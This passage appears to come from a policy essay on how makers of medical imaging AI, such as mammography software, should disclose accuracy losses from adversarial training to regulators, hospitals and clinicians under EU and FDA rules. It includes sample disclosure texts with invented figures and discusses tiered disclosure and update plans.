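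The summary has to cover the clinical evaluation, the remaining risks, the diagnostic alternatives, and any earlier generations of the device and how they differ. If a manufacturer retrains a class III device to resist attacks, the summary should therefore describe the change, though the law doesn't specifically require it to report the accuracy of both versions side by side.

In 2023, *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* described the proposed AI Act as welcome because it would extend public disclosure to all medical AI. The final Act doesn't do this. Its public database covers listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment and public benefits, but a product that is high-risk only because it is a medical device doesn't have to be registered in it.

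### The American approach

The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) addresses the trade-off more directly than EU law does. It suggests adversarial training as a defence against adversarial examples, warns that this may reduce accuracy, and asks manufacturers to explain how they managed the trade-off.

The guidance isn't binding and doesn't specify what a good explanation contains. Its minimum security tests, which also appear in the EU's guidance, are feeding in malformed data and attempting break-ins. Neither measures robust accuracy, so a manufacturer could complete both and have no figure with which to explain its choice.

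The draft was on the FDA's second-tier list for fiscal 2026, according to NSF's *FDA's Roadmap for Guidance Documents 2026*. On 1 October 2026, the FDA moved it up to its top priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

Its advice on labelling would help European hospitals too. Manufacturers should report performance with confidence intervals and break it down by patient group, hospital and type of equipment. If users can choose the decision threshold, manufacturers should show them the results for each setting. With a breakdown by equipment, Swiss hospitals with Philips scanners would have known that ProFound AI's usual threshold might miss more cancers on their machines.

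The FDA also recommends a *model card*, a short, fixed-format summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits. The card has fields for known failure modes, cybersecurity risks and instructions for testing the device locally. It is optional and has no field for accuracy under attack, though a manufacturer could enter that figure as a failure mode.

An appendix gives a completed example for an invented program that looks for "Disease X" in heart traces. In a study of 25,000 patients, the program has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%. The example also converts these rates into counts for 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease. The program correctly flags 168 patients and wrongly flags 136. The example's only statement on security is that the manufacturer carried out cybersecurity testing and submitted the documents. It doesn't include what the testers tried or whether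 they succeeded.

### What manufacturers disclose now

*A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 class IIb radiology products that were on the European market in January 2023. To answer 55 questions about each product, it searched company websites, open-access papers co-written by company staff, and Eudamed, the EU's medical device database. For each question, a product received one point, half a point or none.

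The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Vara's mammography software came first. The gaps were largest where a hospital would look for risks:

| Information | Products that provided at least some of it |
|---|---|
| Performance results | 10 of 14 |
| Any caveats about where or on whom to use the product | 7 of 14 |
| Performance at different sites | 4 of 14 |
| An entry in Eudamed | 4 of 14 |
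| Potential harm from wrong results | 1 of 14 |

The one company that discussed potential harm considered it negligible. Fehr and colleagues found cybersecurity certificates on two company websites. Such certificates usually concern how a company manages its IT, so a hospital wouldn't learn from them how easily somebody could fool the model. The paper's summary of its questions includes no question about accuracy under attack.

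One person did the scoring and spent at most ten minutes on each website. The companies may have told their customers and notified bodies much more, and some will have published more since 2023. But a researcher comparing products, or a hospital that hadn't yet contacted a supplier, would have had little information.

Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found peer-reviewed studies for 66% of 173 CE-marked products in March 2023, compared with 36% of 100 products in 2020. Most of the studies measured diagnostic accuracy, and manufacturers had taken part in more than half of the newer ones. They also note that the clinical evidence companies submit under the MDR isn't public, so a third of the 2023 products had no evidence that an outsider could check.

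*Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (2026) describes the Eudamed database as not yet filled and lacking details of what products do and how manufacturers validated them. It presents the FDA's public database as a better model.

Experience in Japan and the United States shows that a duty to publish achieves little if it doesn't specify the contents or if nobody has done the relevant studies. In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) checked the official package inserts of 20 radiology products and found that none gave complete demographic data on the patients in its studies. The sensitivity of the software alone ranged from 67.7% to 100%, which is hard to interpret without knowing who the patients were. In the United States, the FDA publishes summaries of most of its decisions, but *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested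 on patient outcomes* (2026) reports in its title how few devices have been tested for their effect on patients' health.

### How clinicians read performance figures

*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) reports interviews with clinicians and AI experts. Clinicians wanted to know whether their patient resembled the patients in the training data. They also wanted clinically meaningful figures, clear limits on use, and a format that fits into their work. Participants saw examples of three existing formats, including a model card, and found useful elements in each but considered none sufficient.

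Interviews like these show what clinicians ask for, but not whether a radiologist who reads "specificity 93%" makes better decisions, or whether a radiologist notices a warning about manipulated images six months after installation.

Percentages are also easy to misread when the disease is rare. In the FDA's example, 55% of flagged patients have Disease X, but only about 3% would if the disease were as rare as breast cancer in the Swiss screening data. A hospital therefore needs counts for patients like its own, and a notice written for a specialist clinic could badly mislead a screening service.

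Even plain language can mislead. In its example, the FDA says doctors must assess about two patients to identify one extra patient with the disease. By the FDA's own counts, they would have to test about six (1,000 divided by 168). The "two" comes from a statistical index that combines the reliability of positive and negative results, and a busy doctor would almost certainly misread it.

Boone's experiment on bowel cancer screening comes closest to measuring which trade-off clinicians prefer, but it tested sensitivity against specificity, not accuracy against robustness. To learn what clinicians think about robustness, researchers would have to ask them how many cancers they would accept missing on genuine images to stop an attacker from hiding one. The answer probably depends on whether the clinicians believe such attacks happen.

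### What an adequate file for regulators contains

The file should start with the threat model, meaning who might attack, what they want, and what they can access. Attacks meant to hide cancers need a different test from attacks meant to cause false alarms, and a single robust accuracy figure can conceal how the device performs against each.

The manufacturer should justify its choice of perturbation budget ε. The budget might be the largest change that radiologists fail to notice, or the largest that gets past the device's other safeguards. Other researchers' use of 4/255 is a weak justification, because that value became common in research on photographs. The manufacturer should also state how it measured ε and on what size of image, and give results for several budgets to show whether the model fails gradually or collapses as soon as an attacker exceeds the chosen budget.

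In the file, the manufacturer should describe each attack's method and settings and state whether the testers designed it to beat the device's own defences. Weak attacks make almost any model look robust, so a notified body can't interpret the result without these details.

The manufacturer should report sensitivity and specificity separately for every version it seriously considered, on both genuine and attacked images. It needs to test all versions on the same patients and choose their decision thresholds in the same way. Otherwise, the effect of different thresholds could be mistaken for a loss of accuracy caused by making the model more robust.

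The test set must also be large enough to detect a loss of accuracy, because a finding of "no significant difference" in a small test is little evidence that the robust version is as accurate as the ordinary one. Suppose the set contains 130 cancers, as the Swiss data did, and the robust version finds four fewer than the ordinary one, a loss of about three percentage points. If the ordinary version found seven cancers that the robust one missed, and the robust one found three that the ordinary one missed, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time even if the two versions were equally good. With the same pattern of disagreement, the manufacturer would need roughly 600 cancers for an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level.

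Results for subgroups are usually even less certain, but that isn't a reason to leave them out. A large apparent loss of accuracy in women with dense breasts is worth studying further, even if it might be due to chance.

Finally, the file should explain the choice specifically enough that someone can dispute it. It should state how many false recalls the manufacturer considers as bad as one missed cancer, how many attacks it expects, and which other safeguards it relies on. The short sample below uses invented figures for the mammography program in the screening example and adds a third version.

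> Our threat model is an intruder in a clinic's image archive who has a copy of our model and wants to hide cancers. We allowed changes of up to 4/255 per pixel on full-size images. Radiologists did not notice changes of this size in 200 test images, but noticed some larger ones. We tested the device with AutoAttack and with an attack that an outside team designed for it, using 20,000 examinations, 640 of them with cancer.

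| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary training | 90% | 95% | 0% |
| B: adversarial training, 1/255 | 89% | 94.5% | 15% |
| C: adversarial training, 4/255 | 87% | 93% | 60% |

> In women with dense breasts, sensitivity was 82% for version A and 76% for version C. We chose version A. We treat one missed cancer as being as harmful as 99 false recalls. If 60 women in a group of 10,000 have cancer, attackers would have to target about seven of the 60 before version B did less harm than version A, and about six before version C did. We expect fewer attacks than that, because the program rejects unsigned images and radiologists read each examination before they see the program's result. We will review this decision if a clinic reports an altered image.

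The statement gives a notified body enough information to disagree with it. The body might doubt that clinics will keep the signature check on, or think that the loss for women with dense breasts should have ruled out version C regardless of the average. A full file would add confidence intervals, results at other budgets and the signed test reports.

### What an adequate notice for clinicians contains

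A radiologist doesn't need to know ε. The notice should say what accuracy to expect, what the manufacturer gave up and why, which images to distrust, and what to do on suspicion. For the same program, again with invented figures, it might read:

> In routine screening, this program misses about 6 of every 60 cancers, or about 11 of every 60 in women with dense breasts. It also flags about 5 in every 100 women without cancer. Somebody who deliberately alters an image can make the program miss a cancer. We tested a version that resists this better but did not use it, because for every 10,000 women screened it missed about 2 more cancers and flagged about 200 more women without cancer. Instead, the program checks that each image is unchanged since the scan. Do not rely on a result marked "image not verified" or one that clearly contradicts what you see. If you suspect tampering, read the examination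 without the program, compare it with earlier images, and ask for the original from the scanner. Keep the suspicious file and call the number below.

Keeping the file matters because no one can use a deleted image to trace how an attack happened. Article 13 also requires the instructions to explain, where relevant, how hospitals can collect and interpret the system's logs. A log could show when the image arrived, which version of the model analysed it and whether the signature check passed.

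If the manufacturer had chosen version C, the second paragraph would have to say that the program misses about two more cancers per 10,000 women than a version without this protection. It would also have to say why the manufacturer accepted this, for example because no radiologist reads the images that the program clears. Many companies would be reluctant to print this, but it is what a hospital with well-protected images would most want to know, because the hospital could then ask for the other version.

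### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Publishing a model's weaknesses might help criminals attack it, but how much depends on the details disclosed. An attacker gains little from learning that an ordinary neural network has a robust accuracy near zero, since researchers have published that result many times, and nothing from learning the clean accuracy of a rejected version.

Other details are more useful to an attacker. Finlayson's team fooled medical models using a stand-in network of the same architecture, so naming the exact public network behind a product would save an attacker some guesswork. In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to publish only the class of model, such as a convolutional network, which narrows the search much less. A detector's rule and threshold are more sensitive still, because they would help an attacker design an adaptive attack against it.

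Secrecy is a poor main defence, though, because anyone who buys the device can study it, and employees change jobs. A manufacturer that relies on secrecy alone has no protection once the details get out. Cryptographers have long designed systems assuming that an attacker knows everything except the key. Digital signatures work this way, so a manufacturer can describe its signature check openly as long as the private keys stay secret.

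*Tiered disclosure* gives each audience the details it can use:

| Audience | What it receives | What the manufacturer withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Notified body and authorities | The complete file, and access to the model if they need it | Nothing relevant to the assessment |
| Hospital security staff, under a confidentiality agreement | Threat model, budget, accuracy under attack, known weaknesses | Model parameters, the detector's exact rule and threshold |
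| Clinicians | The short notice | Technical details of the attacks |
| Public | Clean accuracy of the chosen and rejected versions, the kinds of attack tested, and the date | Instructions for repeating a successful attack |

This arrangement is probably compatible with Article 13, which requires manufacturers to inform the organisations that use a system, not the general public. The FDA already separates the two audiences by letting manufacturers leave trade secrets and confidential commercial information out of the public summary. But the one sentence on security in the FDA's example is too little, because it would be the same whether a device resisted every attack or none.

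Tiered disclosure doesn't work when the hospital or clinic is the suspected attacker. A clinic that sends images to an insurer's model may also be entitled to that model's instructions. The manufacturer should then write those instructions assuming that a dishonest reader will see them, and give the details of any detector only to the insurer.

Withholding too much is also dangerous. Hospitals that never learn a model is fragile have less reason to pay for signed images, and attackers who already know about the weakness keep their advantage.

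### Whether it overloads clinicians

Instructions for a medical device can run to many pages, and Article 13 requires information that is both "concise" and "complete". Another warning may go unread, like others already there. Worse, a vague warning such as "images may have been manipulated" seems to shift responsibility to the radiologist, who cannot act on it.

A warning should be included only if it changes what somebody does. A radiologist who sees "Image not verified" knows to ignore the score for this patient. This warning is better placed next to the score on the screen than deep in a manual. Clinicians who want more detail can open the full results from there, and the hospital's security staff can read the part meant for them.

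Short standard documents also have support from clinical practice. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (2026), a qualitative study from a European network, calls for mandatory documentation similar to the leaflet in a box of medicine. It warns that clinicians lack time, training and relevant information from manufacturers, and may refuse to use AI for fear of liability. A fixed format would make products easier to compare and make it harder for manufacturers to omit unfavourable figures. However, many patients don't read medicine leaflets, and clinicians may not read these documents either.

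The FDA's draft treats misunderstood information as a risk to patients, to be managed like any other. Manufacturers can test whether a notice works. A company could give the notice to 20 radiologists and, a few weeks later, have them read a set of examinations with two or three marked as unverified. If most of the radiologists still relied on the scores for those examinations, the notice would have failed, even if it was complete.

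### Updates that shift the balance

A manufacturer may retrain its model after a new attack becomes known, and the new version may find fewer cancers. The AI Act allows manufacturers to plan such changes in advance, and changes planned in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications under the Act. Annex IV requires the technical file to describe these changes in detail, along with the measures that keep the system compliant, and Article 13 requires the instructions to mention them. The MDR has its own rules on changes, so the manufacturer may still need its notified body's approval.

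The United States has a similar arrangement, on which the FDA gives advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that a company can make the changes in an authorised plan without a new application for each one, provided it has specified and validated them beforehand, communicates them, and follows the plan exactly.

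For a defence against attacks, such a plan should state which discoveries lead to retraining, which tests the new version must pass, and how much clean accuracy it may lose. That loss must be measured against the version the notified body first approved. If each update could instead lower sensitivity by one percentage point from the previous version, five permitted updates could reduce sensitivity from 90% to 85%. Among 60 women with cancer, that is three more missed cancers.

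Changing the decision threshold also changes how easily an attacker can cause each kind of error, even if the model stays the same. Lowering it makes a false alarm easier to cause and a cancer harder to hide, because the attacker has to push the cancer's score down further. The figures for accuracy under attack therefore apply only to the threshold at which the manufacturer measured them, and a hospital that can adjust the threshold needs to know this.

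A robust accuracy figure can become outdated even if the device hasn't changed, because a better attack may later lower it. Manufacturers should therefore date the figure, name the attacks used to measure it and regularly repeat the tests with new attacks. Annex IV already requires a plan for evaluating performance after sale, which could include these tests. The FDA's draft suggests that monitoring plans include a way to tell users the results, but notes that the agency generally doesn't require such plans for devices on its most common route to market.

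Each notice also needs a version number. Fehr and colleagues couldn't tell whether the published information about the 14 products described the software then on sale. After an update, clinicians need only a few lines, for example that version 3.2 resists a newly discovered attack and will flag about 50 more healthy women in every 10,000. If the update fixes a serious weakness, the manufacturer may have good reason to delay the technical details until most hospitals have installed it, but not to delay reporting the change in accuracy, which affects patients from the first day.
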